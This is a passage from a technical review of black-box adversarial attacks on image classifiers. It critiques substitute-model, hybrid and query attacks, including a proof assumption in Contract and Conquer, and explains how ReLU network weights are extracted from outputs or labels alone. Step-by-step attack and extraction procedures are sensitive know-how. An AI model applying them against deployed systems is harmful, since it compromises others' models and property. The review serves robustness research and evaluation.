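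The attacker needs the 150,000 queries only once, to train the substitute, and each image then takes at most one more query. Square Attack averaged 147 queries per image in Krone and colleagues' tests on a CIFAR-10 network with the same limit of 8/255. At that rate, 150,000 queries would cover about 1,000 images. An attacker with score access who wants to alter only a few images would therefore need fewer queries with Square Attack.

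*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) lists two other drawbacks of using a substitute: the attacker needs training data that closely resembles the target's, and copying a complicated model takes a lot of computation. Image generators reduce the first problem for everyday objects, but they would help less with, say, a factory's private images of faulty parts, which a public generator probably wasn't trained on.

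### Correcting a substitute during the attack

An attacker who already has a substitute can combine it with a query attack. In *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019), the attacker first runs PGD on a few local models. If the result does not fool the target, the attacker uses it as the starting point for a query attack. This reduced the average number of queries an NES attack needed to make a CIFAR-10 network predict the least likely class from 1,091 to 340.

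The same experiments retrained the local models on the labelled images that the query attack produces as a by-product, and measured how often attacks on the local models fooled the target on fresh images. Retraining on images from NES attacks raised this rate from 60.6% to 77.9% on MNIST but lowered it from 65.6% to 33.4% on CIFAR-10. With images from AutoZOOM, another query attack, the CIFAR-10 rate fell to 8.6%. The suggested explanation is that an attack's queries are all slight variations on a few originals, too alike to teach a model about other natural images.

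*Learning Black-Box Attackers with Transferable Priors and Query Feedback* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) makes better use of the same kind of data by fitting the target's slopes. Querying the target before and after a small change to the input gives its slope in one direction, and the method adjusts the substitute so that the substitute's gradient predicts the same slope, up to a scale factor. The attack alternates between white-box steps on the substitute and queries to the target. On Inception-v3, under an ℓ₂ limit, it averaged 295.7 queries with a fixed substitute and 243.8 with an updated one. Fitting only the slopes averaged 257.8 queries, compared with 276.8 for fitting only the scores.

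The updated substitute also helped on new images, where it reduced the average from 183.0 queries to 151.3 without further training. These savings are modest, and most of the benefit came from using a pretrained substitute, since the query attack alone averaged 874.5 queries in the same tests.

### A simulator trained in advance

Training on the target's answers uses up queries, so Ma, Chen and Yong (2021), in *Simulating Unknown Target Models for Query-Efficient Black-box Attacks*, did most of the training before the attack. They ran the Bandits attack on 14 known networks and recorded the queries and answers. They then trained a single network, the Simulator, to imitate any of those networks after seeing the first part of an attack on it. In each training task, the Simulator adapted to the first 50 of 100 query pairs, then predicted the answers to the other 50. They used meta-learning,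 adjusting the Simulator's starting weights so that this adaptation worked well across many networks.

The attacker sends the first ten pairs of queries to a new target and fine-tunes the Simulator on the target's outputs. After that, the attacker sends only every fifth pair to the target and the rest to the Simulator.

The results show a reduction in queries of about half at best, far less than the "several orders of magnitude" claimed in the abstract. On one CIFAR-10 network, under an ℓ₂ limit, Bandits averaged 151 queries and the Simulator version 92. On another, the average fell from 107 to 48. In an ablation on the first network, a completely untrained network replaced the Simulator and was fine-tuned only during the attack. The average was 105, so advance training accounts for only 13 of the 59 queries saved, and the other 46 came from querying the target less often.

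The Simulator is a substitute model that receives most of the query pairs Bandits would have sent to the target. The attacker estimates a gradient from its outputs, even though they have its weights and could compute its gradients exactly. The method is therefore still a query attack, not a white-box attack on the substitute.

### Contract and Conquer

None of these methods guarantees success. *Contract And Conquer* (Chistyakova and Pautov, 2026) proves that its substitute attack finds an adversarial example within a fixed number of rounds. Chistyakova and Pautov describe the lack of guarantees as a weakness of known black-box attacks, but at least one earlier attack had a guarantee. *Certifiable Black-Box Attacks with Randomized Adversarial Examples* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proposed an attack that guarantees a probability of success before the attacker tries the result on the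 target.

Contract and Conquer attacks one image x at a time and works with labels or scores. It can change each colour value by at most δ, where colour values range from 0 to 1.

1. Draw 10,000 images from a separate data set and keep the 299 closest to x. Ask the target to label them, and add x itself with its correct label.
2. Train a substitute on these 300 examples until it agrees with the target on every one, with a minimum margin of confidence. This training on another model's answers is known as distillation.
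3. Run a white-box attack on the substitute to find a misclassified input z₁ within δ of x. The authors use a version of PGD with momentum, in which each step also takes account of earlier gradients.
4. Submit z₁ to the target. If it fools the target too, stop.
5. Otherwise, add z₁ to the training data with the label the target gave it.
6. Shrink the search region. The next input, z₂, must lie within δ of x and also within t times the distance from x to z₁, measured from z₁. The factor t is slightly below 1.
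7. Train a new substitute and repeat. Each new input must be closer to the last failure than that failure was to the one before it, by at least the factor t.

The 299 neighbours are still different photographs, almost certainly much further than δ from x. So x is the only labelled point inside the search region at the start, and the attacker learns about the rest of the region from failed attempts.

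### The bound on the number of rounds

According to Chistyakova and Pautov's lemma, the attack succeeds by round n − 1 at the latest, where n satisfies

(n − 1) ln t ≤ ln ε − ln δ − ln γ.

The symbols have the following meanings.

- t is the shrinking factor, between 0 and 1.
- δ is the largest change allowed to any colour value, the quantity that other attack papers usually call ε.
- ε is a margin of confidence in this formula. On every training example, the substitute's score for the target's label must exceed its next highest score by more than 2ε.
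- γ is the steepest slope of any substitute in the search region, over all rounds. If no colour value changes by more than r, no class score changes by more than γr.

Without the logarithms, the condition is tⁿ⁻¹ · δ ≤ ε/γ. The left side is the maximum possible distance between two successive inputs after n − 1 contractions. The right side is a distance from a training example within which the substitute's label cannot change.

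Chistyakova and Pautov use t = 0.99 and δ = 0.125 in their experiments. If, for example, ε = 0.1 and γ = 10, the distance must shrink from 0.125 to ε/γ = 0.01, a factor of 12.5. This takes ln 12.5/(−ln 0.99) ≈ 2.526/0.01005 ≈ 251.3 rounds, or 252 rounded up.

The number of rounds depends only weakly on γ, but γ = 10 is probably too low. In an undefended network, a change of 4/255 can often take the score of the correct class from nearly 1 to nearly 0, which requires a γ of at least about 60. The bound then rises to about 430 rounds. Choosing t = 0.9 would cut the original 252 rounds to 24, but the search region would shrink much faster, and the proof requires the attack on the substitute to keep succeeding inside that region.

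### What the guarantee assumes

To prove this, suppose that zⱼ₋₁ and zⱼ, the inputs from two successive rounds, are less than ε/γ apart. The substitute in round j has learned the target's label for zⱼ₋₁, with a lead of more than 2ε over every other class. Moving from zⱼ₋₁ to zⱼ changes each score by less than ε, so the lead cannot shrink by as much as 2ε, and the substitute gives both inputs the same label. The substitute misclassifies zⱼ, so this label is wrong. The target gave the same label to zⱼ₋₁, so it had already misclassified zⱼ₋₁.

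The algorithm as written stops only if the target and the substitute assign the same wrong class, but the proof shows only that the target's label is wrong. This small mismatch disappears if the attacker stops at any wrong label.

A larger difficulty is that the lemma assumes zⱼ fools the substitute, meaning that the white-box attack on the substitute succeeds in every round. Consider a target with no adversarial example in the region, such as the three-input classifier from the first section when each coordinate may change by at most 0.08. The target gives the correct label for every point the attacker submits, and each new substitute learns that label at the latest point. Once the search region extends less than ε/γ from that point, the substitute must give the correct label everywhere in the region, so no white-box attack on it can succeed. The assumption therefore fails by the round in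 which the theorem would otherwise guarantee success.

The theorem therefore implicitly assumes that the target is vulnerable, because its assumptions can hold in every round only if an adversarial example exists. Without the assumption about the white-box attack, the same proof shows only that, within the stated number of rounds, the attacker either fools the target or fails to fool their own substitute. Failing to fool the substitute does not show that the target is robust, because by then the search has narrowed to a small area around the last failure, and an adversarial example may exist elsewhere within δ of x.

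Chistyakova and Pautov say that an attacker can check in practice whether the substitute fits its data and whether the white-box attack succeeds, but the attacker can check each round only by running it. By the time they can check round 250, they know whether they have fooled the target. The attacker also can't check the value of γ in advance unless the substitute's design limits its slopes, because γ covers substitutes that have not been trained yet. Chistyakova and Pautov say they want to weaken the assumption about the white-box attack in future work.

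There is also some evidence that the assumption gets harder to satisfy as failures accumulate. Training a substitute on failed attacks with their correct labels resembles adversarial training. In *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, retraining local MNIST models on an attack's by-products reduced PGD's success rate against those models from 96.6% to 25.2%.

Chistyakova and Pautov want to prove that a given model is not robust, for example to check it against future regulations. A single misclassified input within the limit proves this, whichever attack found it. The guarantee would be more useful if testers could use it to predict that the search would succeed, but they can't do so without assuming the answer.

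### Results on ImageNet

The experiments used 100 images per data set and allowed up to 500 queries per image on ImageNet. Contract and Conquer succeeded on every image. The table shows its average number of queries and the average size of its changes, measured by the largest change to any colour value. The last column gives the smallest average among the competing methods. GeoDA is another attack that uses only labels.

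| Target and access | Queries | Average change | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, labels | 487.95 | 0.153 | 0.180 (GeoDA) |
| Vision transformer, labels | 488.91 | 0.165 | 0.190 (GeoDA) |
| ResNet-50, scores | 489.93 | 0.122 | 0.250 (Square Attack) |
| Vision transformer, scores | 488.60 | 0.144 | 0.250 (Square Attack) |

The attack may not need 488 queries to succeed. After its first success, it restarts with a smaller δ and uses the remaining budget to look for a closer adversarial example. The starting labels take up 300 of the queries. For each image, the attacker also has to train a new substitute in every round, with 100 passes through the data each time.

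The average change of 0.153, about 39 levels out of 255, is nearly ten times the usual ImageNet limit of 4/255 (about 0.016). A model could be fully robust at 4/255 and still misclassify every one of these images. Earlier query attacks on ImageNet also used a smaller limit, 0.05. With score access and that limit, Square Attack never failed on a ResNet-50 and averaged 73 queries in Andriushchenko and colleagues' tests. Square Attack always uses the whole allowance, so its 0.250 in the table reflects the limit that Chistyakova and Pautov gave it.

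The changes were smaller on CIFAR-10. With access to a ResNet-50's labels, Contract and Conquer made an average change of 0.061 after 291 queries, which is about 16 pixel levels, or twice the usual limit. GeoDA's average change was 0.071, and it failed on 4% of the images.

The ImageNet averages also conflict with the stated set-up, because the average could not be 0.153 if every change stayed within δ = 0.125. One possible explanation is that the attack begins from randomly shifted copies of x. If the search region were centred on the shifted copy, changes could reach 0.25, which is also the size reported for Square Attack. But the paper centres the region on x and lists Square Attack's limit as 32/255, or about 0.125.

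The perfect success rate is not evidence for the guarantee either. After the 300 starting labels, 200 queries remain, enough for at most 20 rounds of ten inputs each. Over those rounds, the permitted distance between successive inputs shrinks by only 18%. With ε = 0.1, the bound would apply within 20 rounds only if γ were below 1. Even with ε = 0.5, the largest margin possible for scores between 0 and 1, γ would have to be below 5. Like Papernot and colleagues' attack, this one probably succeeded because inputs that fool one network often fool another, especially when the attacker is allowed to make large changes.

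## When an attack on a substitute also fools the target

Every attack on a substitute, including Contract and Conquer, depends on transfer, and some pairs of models share far more adversarial examples than others. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, summarise an analysis in which Demontis and colleagues attribute this difference to the size of the target's input gradients, the alignment between the two models' gradients, and the variability of the loss surface on which the attacker computes the attack. Large gradients make a target easier to fool whichever substitute the attacker uses, while the other two causes depend on the substitute.

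### Gradient similarity

Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, measure alignment by the cosine of the angle between the two gradients at the same input:

S = (∇ₓL_F · ∇ₓL_G) / (‖∇ₓL_F‖ · ‖∇ₓL_G‖),

where F is the substitute, G is the target and L is each model's loss. S is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

In this example, the target is the three-input classifier with weights (2, −1, 0.5), and the attacker starts from the input that it scores at 0.3. If the attacker moves the input a distance r in the direction computed from the substitute's gradient, the target's score falls by r × 2.29 × S, where 2.29 is the length of the weight vector. A white-box attacker needs r = 0.13 to flip the label, and an attacker with a substitute needs 0.13/S. The table gives four linear substitutes, each with a constant that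 makes it label the input correctly without affecting its gradient.

| Substitute's weights | Cosine with target | Distance needed (ℓ₂) | Does a sign step of 0.1 flip the target's label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1, −0.5) | 0.90 | 0.14 | No |
| (1, −2, 0.5) | 0.81 | 0.16 | Yes |
| (0.5, −1, 2) | 0.57 | 0.23 | Yes |
| (1, 2, 0.5) | 0.05 | 2.75 | No |

The last column shows that the cosine is only a rough guide for ℓ∞ attacks, which use just the signs of the gradient. The attack from the substitute with a cosine of 0.90 fails because one sign is wrong. The substitute with a cosine of 0.57 has every sign right, so it gives exactly the white-box attack. With thousands of coordinates, a single wrong sign matters much less.

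### Smoothness

Zimmer and Karame measure how quickly the loss gradient changes as the input changes. Their measure, σ, is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. A smooth model has a small σ, so its gradient stays accurate over a longer distance.

Zimmer and Karame argue that smoothness has opposite effects on the two kinds of black-box attack. Attackers' substitutes are typically smooth, so their adversarial examples should transfer better to a smooth target than to a rough one whose gradients point elsewhere. Against query attacks, a smooth target should do better. If the loss must rise by c to cause an error, and the gradient g has length ‖g‖, the attacker needs a change of at least

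c/‖g‖ − 2σc²/‖g‖³.

With c = 1 and ‖g‖ = 2, this minimum is 0.5 for a linear loss and 0.375 for σ = 0.5, so a rougher surface can have adversarial examples closer to the original. The formula has no term for queries and limits every attacker, including one who has the target's weights. It is relevant to query attacks because they can search the target's own surface.

### The bound on transfer

Zimmer and Karame also give an upper bound on the probability of transfer, meaning that both models classify the original input correctly and both misclassify the altered one. The bound is the sum of two fractions, one for each model, of the form

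ξ / [ L_min − εB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − σε² ].

- ξ is the model's average loss on ordinary data, so an inaccurate model has a larger fraction.
- L_min is the smallest loss that any wrong label gets on an ordinary input. It is large if the model firmly rejects wrong labels.
- ε is the largest allowed change in Euclidean length, and B is the greatest length of the model's gradient. Together they limit how far a change can move the loss.
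- S is here the highest gradient similarity on any input, and both fractions share it. The factor in round brackets is 2 for identical directions, 1.71 for right angles and 1 for opposite directions.
- σ is the model's roughness, at its highest over the data.

The bound holds only if ε is small enough to keep both denominators positive. Anything that shrinks a denominator raises the bound.

The formula does not fully support Zimmer and Karame's conclusion that the bound falls as the target becomes less smooth. A less smooth target has a larger σ, which shrinks the target's denominator and raises the bound. The bound can fall only if something else changes enough to compensate, and they suggest gradient similarity. They compared a substitute trained at a learning rate of 0.1 with targets trained at various rates. (The learning rate is the size of the steps by which training adjusts the weights.)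 The median cosine similarity between the substitute's and target's gradients was about 0.25 for targets trained at high rates and approached 0 as the rate fell.

The similarity term has little effect, however. If L_min is 4, εB is 1 and σε² is 0.5, lowering S from 0.25 to 0 raises the denominator from 1.71 to 1.79, which cuts the target's fraction by about 5%. If the rougher surface also raises σε² from 0.5 to 0.6, that reduction disappears. Support for the claim therefore has to come from the experiments.

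### Training the same network at different learning rates

Zimmer and Karame trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 for up to 200 passes through the data. They varied one training setting at a time and averaged three runs for each setting. Learning rates ranged from 0.0001 to 0.4, with a default of 0.1. They tested single networks and ensembles of three, five or seven networks that average their outputs. In some ensembles every network was trained on the full data set, and in others each was trained on a separate part of it.

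Both attacks were run on 1,000 test images and could change each colour value by at most 8/255. The transfer attack was the Common Weakness attack, which looks for changes that fool many substitutes at once and lie in a flat region of high loss. Its ten substitutes had various architectures and were all trained with default settings. The query attack was Square Attack, with a limit of 500 queries. The table shows some of the results, with an ensemble of three networks trained on separate, similar shares of the data.

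| Target | Learning rate | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy, transfer | Robust accuracy, queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |
| Single network | 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% |
| Single network | 0.1 | 95% | 0% | 26% |
| Ensemble of three | 0.0001 | 75% | 62% | 20% |
| Ensemble of three | 0.001 | 83% | 66% | 32% |
| Ensemble of three | 0.1 | 92% | 7% | 48% |
| Ensemble of three | 0.4 | 92% | 2% | 44% |

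According to the abstract, a lower learning rate improves robustness to transfer attacks "by up to 64%", and a higher one improves robustness to query attacks "by up to 28%". Both figures are percentage-point increases in the ensemble's robust accuracy, which rose from 2% to 66% (33-fold) against transfer attacks and from 20% to 48% (2.4-fold) against query attacks.

The 28-point difference is between the lowest learning rate and the default, so this ensemble loses that much when a developer lowers the rate from the default. Raising the rate above the default didn't help it, though an ensemble of seven gained 7 points when the rate rose from 0.1 to 0.4. The gain against transfer attacks is larger and starts from the default rate, but raising the rate also reduced the ordinary accuracy of the ensemble of three by 9 points.

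Less weight decay (a penalty on large weights), less momentum and larger batches also raised robustness to transfer attacks, mostly in the ensembles trained on separate data. The pattern was weaker on ImageNet, where lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001 raised robust accuracy against transfer attacks from 11% to 20% but lowered ordinary accuracy from 69% to 47% and robust accuracy against query attacks from 34% to 12%.

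### Why "black-box robustness" is not one quantity

The problem is clearest in the single networks. The network trained at a learning rate of 0.0001 looks far more robust than the default network under a transfer attack, but only half as robust under Square Attack. A single figure for "black-box robustness" would hide this reversal. Such a figure is informative only if it is reported with the substitutes, the query budget and the kind of output the target returns.

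An attacker who can query the target can usually try a transfer attack too, so the lower of the robust accuracies against the two attacks is the more relevant figure. Zimmer and Karame searched 100 combinations of settings for those that gave high values of both this figure and ordinary accuracy. For a single network, the chosen settings gave 87% ordinary accuracy, 51% robust accuracy against transfer attacks and 30% against query attacks.

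They present this as a good trade-off compared with existing defences, including adversarial training. But in their comparison, adversarial training was more robust to both attacks in all four kinds of model. For a single network, it reached 69% against transfer attacks and 68% against query attacks, with 86% ordinary accuracy. Its drawback was the computing time it needed, up to 40 GPU hours per model. The conflict between the two kinds of robustness therefore comes from these training settings, and a defence can improve both.

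The transfer figures also depend on the attacker's choice of substitutes. All ten substitutes used default settings, unlike the most resistant targets. Zimmer and Karame did not report what happens when the attacker trains substitutes at the same low learning rate as those targets, which might realign their gradients. The 66% is therefore only an upper bound.

### Robust models as substitutes

The choice of substitute matters a great deal when the target is adversarially trained. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) built ordinary and adversarially trained versions of 36 ImageNet architectures. Their main experiment used 2,000 images, with four small architectures as substitutes and eight larger ones as targets, in both versions. Their attack, MIG, follows gradients averaged over darkened copies of the image, which helps it transfer between architectures. It could change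 each colour value by up to 16 out of 255.

The table shows the targets' average accuracy, so lower numbers mean better transfer. The last row averages the accuracies that Awad and colleagues list for unaltered images.

| Substitute | Adversarially trained target | Ordinary target |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Ordinary | 48.09% | 32.88% |
| No attack | 64.3% | 78.3% |

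Against adversarially trained targets, attacks made on an ordinary substitute lowered accuracy by about 16 points, and attacks made on an adversarially trained substitute lowered it by about 51. The adversarially trained substitute did better in all 32 pairings. Against ordinary targets, its average advantage was only 6 points, and it did worse in five of 32 pairings. Three of those five paired a small network with a larger one of the same family. For example, attacks made on an ordinary DenseNet-121 reduced the accuracy of an ordinary DenseNet-201 to 8.45%, while attacks made on an adversarially trained DenseNet-121 reduced it to 11.95%. An ordinary network from the target's family can therefore be a better substitute than an adversarially trained one, but the attacker has to know which family the target belongs to.

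Awad and colleagues attribute the pattern to what the models learn. They mapped which pixels most affected the output for a picture of an ostrich. The adversarially trained network relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary one relied on feather texture and patches of background. If robust models all rely on the same visible parts of an object, a change that disrupts those parts should fool many of them. This explanation is plausible, but a few example images are weak evidence. Measured cosine similarities between the models' gradients would make it stronger. Adversarial training also tends to flatten the loss surface around each input, which may contribute to the pattern.

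The models trained against changes of at most 2 levels, but the transfer attack used 16. White-box PGD reduced all 36 adversarially trained models to at most 12.8% accuracy even at 5 levels, so the targets had almost no robustness at 16. The experiment shows that robust models share weaknesses outside the range they trained for, but it does not establish how well robust substitutes work within that range.

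Still, it casts doubt on tests that attack a robust model only from ordinary substitutes. Zimmer and Karame's figure of 69% for adversarial training against transfer might fall if their ten substitutes included robust models. In *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025) used adversarially trained substitutes to guide a query attack on defended models, and got their best results by combining two such substitutes.

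### What a substitute's gradient is worth in queries

An attacker who can query the target can test a direction taken from the substitute instead of assuming that it transfers. This is called a hybrid attack, and the direction is called a transfer prior. A transfer prior can save many queries even if it is only slightly aligned with the target's gradient.

Let α be the cosine between the two gradients and D the number of coordinates. A random direction captures on average 1/D of the target gradient's squared length, and the substitute's direction captures α², as much as α²D random directions. For a 224 × 224 colour image, D is 150,528, which gives the following values.

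| Cosine α | Equivalent number of random directions |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,505 |
| 0.02 | 60 |
| 0.002 | 0.6 |

The attacker can compute the substitute's gradient without querying the target. A cosine of −0.1 between the two models' gradients is as useful as one of 0.1, because one query along the substitute's gradient shows that the attacker should reverse it. At a cosine of 0.002, a query along the substitute's gradient is less useful than one along a random direction. On CIFAR-10, where images have 3,072 coordinates, the median cosine of 0.25 that Zimmer and Karame measured would make the substitute's gradient as useful as 192 random directions.

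*Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2019) turned this into an iterative attack for targets that return scores.

1. Compute the substitute's gradient at the current image and scale it to length 1, which gives the direction v.
2. Estimate α. A query along v gives the target's slope in that direction, and ten random directions give an estimate of its gradient's full length. The ratio of the two is α. The attacker repeats the length estimate only every ten steps, because it changes slowly.
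3. Choose a weight λ between 0 and 1 from α, D and the number of queries q.
4. Query the target along q = 50 directions of the form √λ · v + √(1 − λ) · u, where u is a fresh random direction at right angles to v. Combine the answers into a gradient estimate, as NES does.
5. Take a PGD step along the estimate.

Cheng and colleagues derived the best λ exactly. It is 0 if α² is at most 1/(D + 2q − 2), and 1 if α² is at least (2q − 1)/(D + 2q − 2), and it rises gradually in between. On Inception-v3, where D is 268,203, these limits correspond to cosines of about 0.0019 and 0.019. Below the lower limit, the attacker ignores the substitute and relies only on queries. Above the upper limit, the attacker takes a white-box step along the substitute's gradient and skips the 50 queries, because they would not improve the estimate enough to matter. The best λ fell during the attack because the substitute's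 gradient became less useful as the image moved away from the original.

With a ResNet-152 as the substitute, the average number of queries fell from 673 to 265 on ResNet-50, from 749 to 331 on VGG-16 and from 1,309 to 745 on Inception-v3. The saving was largest, at 61%, on ResNet-50, which belongs to the same family as the substitute. Keeping λ fixed at 0.5 removed most of the saving, and the attack on ResNet-50 then averaged 635 queries. Every test direction had such a large component along v that the attacker kept measuring nearly the same slope.

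These savings depend on a well-matched substitute. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, notes that the substitute in this method was trained on the same data as the target. If the target's training data were private, an attacker would probably start with a lower cosine.

### When the substitute is a poor match

Ma and colleagues extended the idea to targets that return only labels. Their attack, Prior-OPT, looks for the direction from the original image in which the decision boundary is closest. They proved that, with one substitute, the squared cosine between the estimated and true gradients has an expected value of

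α² + (1 − α²)/(D − 1) · [ (2/π)(q − 2) + 1 ].

The first term comes from the substitute and the second from q − 1 random directions. With q = 200 and a 224 × 224 image, the random directions contribute about 0.0008. If the cosine α is 0.1, the substitute adds 0.01, and matching that total without a substitute would take about 2,560 random directions. If α is 0.001, the estimate is about as good as it would be without the substitute.

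By this formula, a bad substitute does almost no harm, but the formula counts directions instead of queries. Each random direction takes one query, because the attacker needs only the sign of the slope. To decide how much weight to give the substitute, the attacker has to measure distances to the boundary by bisection, which takes several queries per distance. If the substitute is useless, those queries are wasted.

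The table shows this effect in experiments on ImageNet. It lists the average ℓ₂ size of the change after 10,000 queries, so smaller is better. Swin and ViT are vision transformers, while ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 are convolutional networks.

| Target | No substitute | ResNet-50 as substitute | Several substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 4.754 | 2.158 | 1.605 (five) |
| Swin | 9.899 | 9.625 | 2.577 (five) |
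| ViT | 4.572 | 5.195 | 3.609 (two) |

Using ResNet-50 as the substitute more than halved the change on a closely related model but barely helped on Swin. On ViT, it reduced the average change from 25.290 to 22.704 after 2,000 queries, but by 5,000 queries it made the attack worse. This fits the fall in alignment that Cheng and colleagues saw as their attack progressed. Adding transformer substitutes fixed the problem, because each one supplies a new direction that can capture a part of the gradient the others miss.

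Yang and colleagues' hybrid attack was less sensitive to the choice of substitute. It averaged 279.6 queries against Inception-v3 with a fixed ResNet-50 as the substitute and 336.6 with a VGG-16. By itself, the transfer attack it builds on succeeded on only 49.0% of the images, while the hybrid succeeded on about 99%. But Square Attack, which uses no substitute, averaged 142.3 queries against VGG-16, compared with 145.5 for the version of the hybrid that updates its substitute, a ResNet-152. Against ResNet-50, whose architecture is closer to the substitute's, Square Attack averaged 401.4 queries and the hybrid 178.7.

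The gap between familiar and unfamiliar targets widens when the attacker can make few queries. In *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, Song, Go and Jung (2026) tested MCGAttack with at most 100 queries per image. This attack trains a generator of adversarial changes on substitutes, then adapts it to the target. It fooled ResNet-50 on 82.6% of images, averaging about four queries per success. It succeeded on only 23.8% of images against Swin and 20.9% against MambaVision, a newer kind of network that is not purely convolutional. Song and colleagues were promoting a rival attack, so they had little incentive to tune MCGAttack, but tuning alone probably doesn't explain such a large difference between targets. Preparing the generator took about 19 hours of computation, and an attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture can't tell beforehand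 whether the attack will work well enough to justify that time.

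## How many queries it takes to match a white-box attacker

A substitute that matches the target poorly can waste queries. An attacker who recovered the target's exact weights would have a perfect substitute and could run PGD on it without querying the target again. The number of queries needed to recover the weights is therefore an upper bound on the number needed to match a white-box attacker on every input at once. Cryptographers have worked on exact recovery since 2020. Theorists have proved lower bounds on the number of queries an attacker needs for a few simple classifiers.

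### How kinks reveal a neuron's weights

Exact recovery of a network's weights relies on the ReLU, the function max(0, t), which many networks apply to each neuron's weighted sum. When the sum is negative, the neuron is "inactive" and outputs 0. When it is positive, the neuron is "active" and outputs the sum unchanged. As long as no neuron switches between these states, the network is a linear function of its input. When one switches, the slope of the output changes abruptly. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) used these changes in slope to recover weights, much as a codebreaker recovers a cipher's secret key from chosen messages.

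Suppose a network with three inputs has a hidden neuron with weights (2, −1, 0.5) and a constant term, or bias, of −1, and the output layer multiplies this neuron's output by 3. The network may have other hidden neurons. An attacker who sees the network's exact output can proceed as follows.

1. Find a kink. Along a straight line through the input space, the output consists of straight pieces. The attacker measures the slope in two places and, if the slopes differ, keeps halving the interval between them until they have located the kink. Say it is at (0.5, 0, 0), where the neuron's sum is exactly 0.
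2. Measure how sharply the output bends along each coordinate. The attacker raises the coordinate by 0.01, then lowers it by 0.01, adds the two outputs and subtracts twice the output at the kink. Neurons that don't switch cancel out. What remains is 3 × 0.01 times the size of the weight, so the three results are 0.06, 0.03 and 0.015.
3. Find the relative signs by changing two coordinates together. The first and second coordinates give 0.03. Weights of the same sign would have given 0.09, so these two have opposite signs. The first and third coordinates give 0.075, which is 0.06 + 0.015, so their signs agree.
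4. Work out the bias from the position of the kink, where the sum has to be 0.

The attacker now knows that the weights are proportional to (1, −0.5, 0.25), with a bias of −0.5. The scale doesn't matter, because doubling a neuron's weights and bias and halving the weight on its output leaves the network's answers unchanged. But the attacker still doesn't know the sign, because a neuron with weights (−1, 0.5, −0.25) and a bias of 0.5 would have an equally sharp kink in the same place. The two candidates are active on opposite sides of the kink, so the attacker can't compute the neuron's output without knowing which is right.

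In this example, steps 2 and 3 take 11 queries. They take about 3,100 for a neuron with 784 inputs, the number of pixels in an MNIST digit.

Once the attacker has the whole first layer, they can compute its outputs for any input, treat those outputs as the inputs to the second layer, and recover that layer in the same way. Deeper layers are harder because the attacker can't choose their inputs freely. A ReLU never outputs a negative number, and when a neuron outputs 0, the attacker can't measure the weights that connect it to the next layer. To recover all of a deeper neuron's weights, the attacker therefore has to combine measurements from several of its kinks, with different earlier neurons active at each.

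Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov extracted an MNIST network with 128 hidden neurons and 100,480 weights in under an hour, using about three million (2^21.5) queries. The copy's output differed from the original's by at most about 2^−25. Measuring each of the 128 neurons once would take only about 400,000 queries, so the rest were presumably used to find kinks and to measure some neurons more than once. A deeper network with 4,020 weights took about 370,000 queries.

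### The missing signs

The 2020 attack found the remaining unknown, each neuron's sign, largely by trial and error. A layer of n neurons has 2ⁿ possible combinations of signs, which is manageable for 20 neurons but far too many to try for 256. The attack needed a reasonable number of queries, but its computing time grew exponentially with the width of the network.

Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues removed this obstacle in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) with a method they call the neuron wiggle. At one of the neuron's kinks, the attacker makes a small move that changes the neuron's sum a lot and the other neurons' sums much less, then makes the opposite move from the same point. The ReLU blocks the change on the inactive side but lets it through to the output on the active side, so the side with the larger effect on the output is probably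 the active one. Other neurons add noise, so the attacker repeats the test at about 200 points and compares the totals.

They tried this on a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.2 million weights. Finding all 2,048 signs took 32 minutes on a 256-core computer, whereas an exhaustive search would have had to try 2^256 combinations for each layer. The experiment covered only the signs, and they relied on the methods from 2020 for the rest of the attack.

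### Extraction from labels alone

An attacker who sees only the labels can't see these kinks, but can still find the decision boundary. In a ReLU network, the boundary consists of flat pieces and bends only where some neuron switches. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) uses these bends in place of kinks in the output.

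The attacker finds a point on the boundary by bisection, as in HopSkipJump, follows that flat piece of the boundary until it bends, and measures the boundary's direction on each side of the bend. These two directions determine a small part of the surface on which the neuron switches. After finding several bends that belong to the same neuron, the attacker can reconstruct the whole surface, and the direction perpendicular to it gives the neuron's weights up to scale and sign. To find the sign, the attacker follows the boundary both ways from a bend and measures the distance to the next bend caused by a later layer. That distance tends to be shorter on the active side because the neuron still influences later layers there.

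The 2024 paper reports the extraction of a CIFAR-10 network with 832 hidden neurons and 935,370 weights. The best earlier attack that used only labels had handled four neurons. But according to *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026), the sign-recovery step computed the boundary's directions from the trained network's weights and read the neurons' states directly, so the attack was not completely black-box. A later version of the 2024 paper includes a full black-box extraction, but of an artificial network with three hidden layers of 32 neurons. Its designers chose orthogonal weights, and biases that keep each neuron active about half the time. Both choices make the signs much easier to find.

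### Neurons that almost never switch

All these attacks depend on observing each neuron switch between active and inactive. Canales-Martínez and colleagues found no neurons that were always active in their trained networks, and the 2024 paper treats such obstacles as unlikely in normal training. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) reaches a different conclusion for deeper networks.

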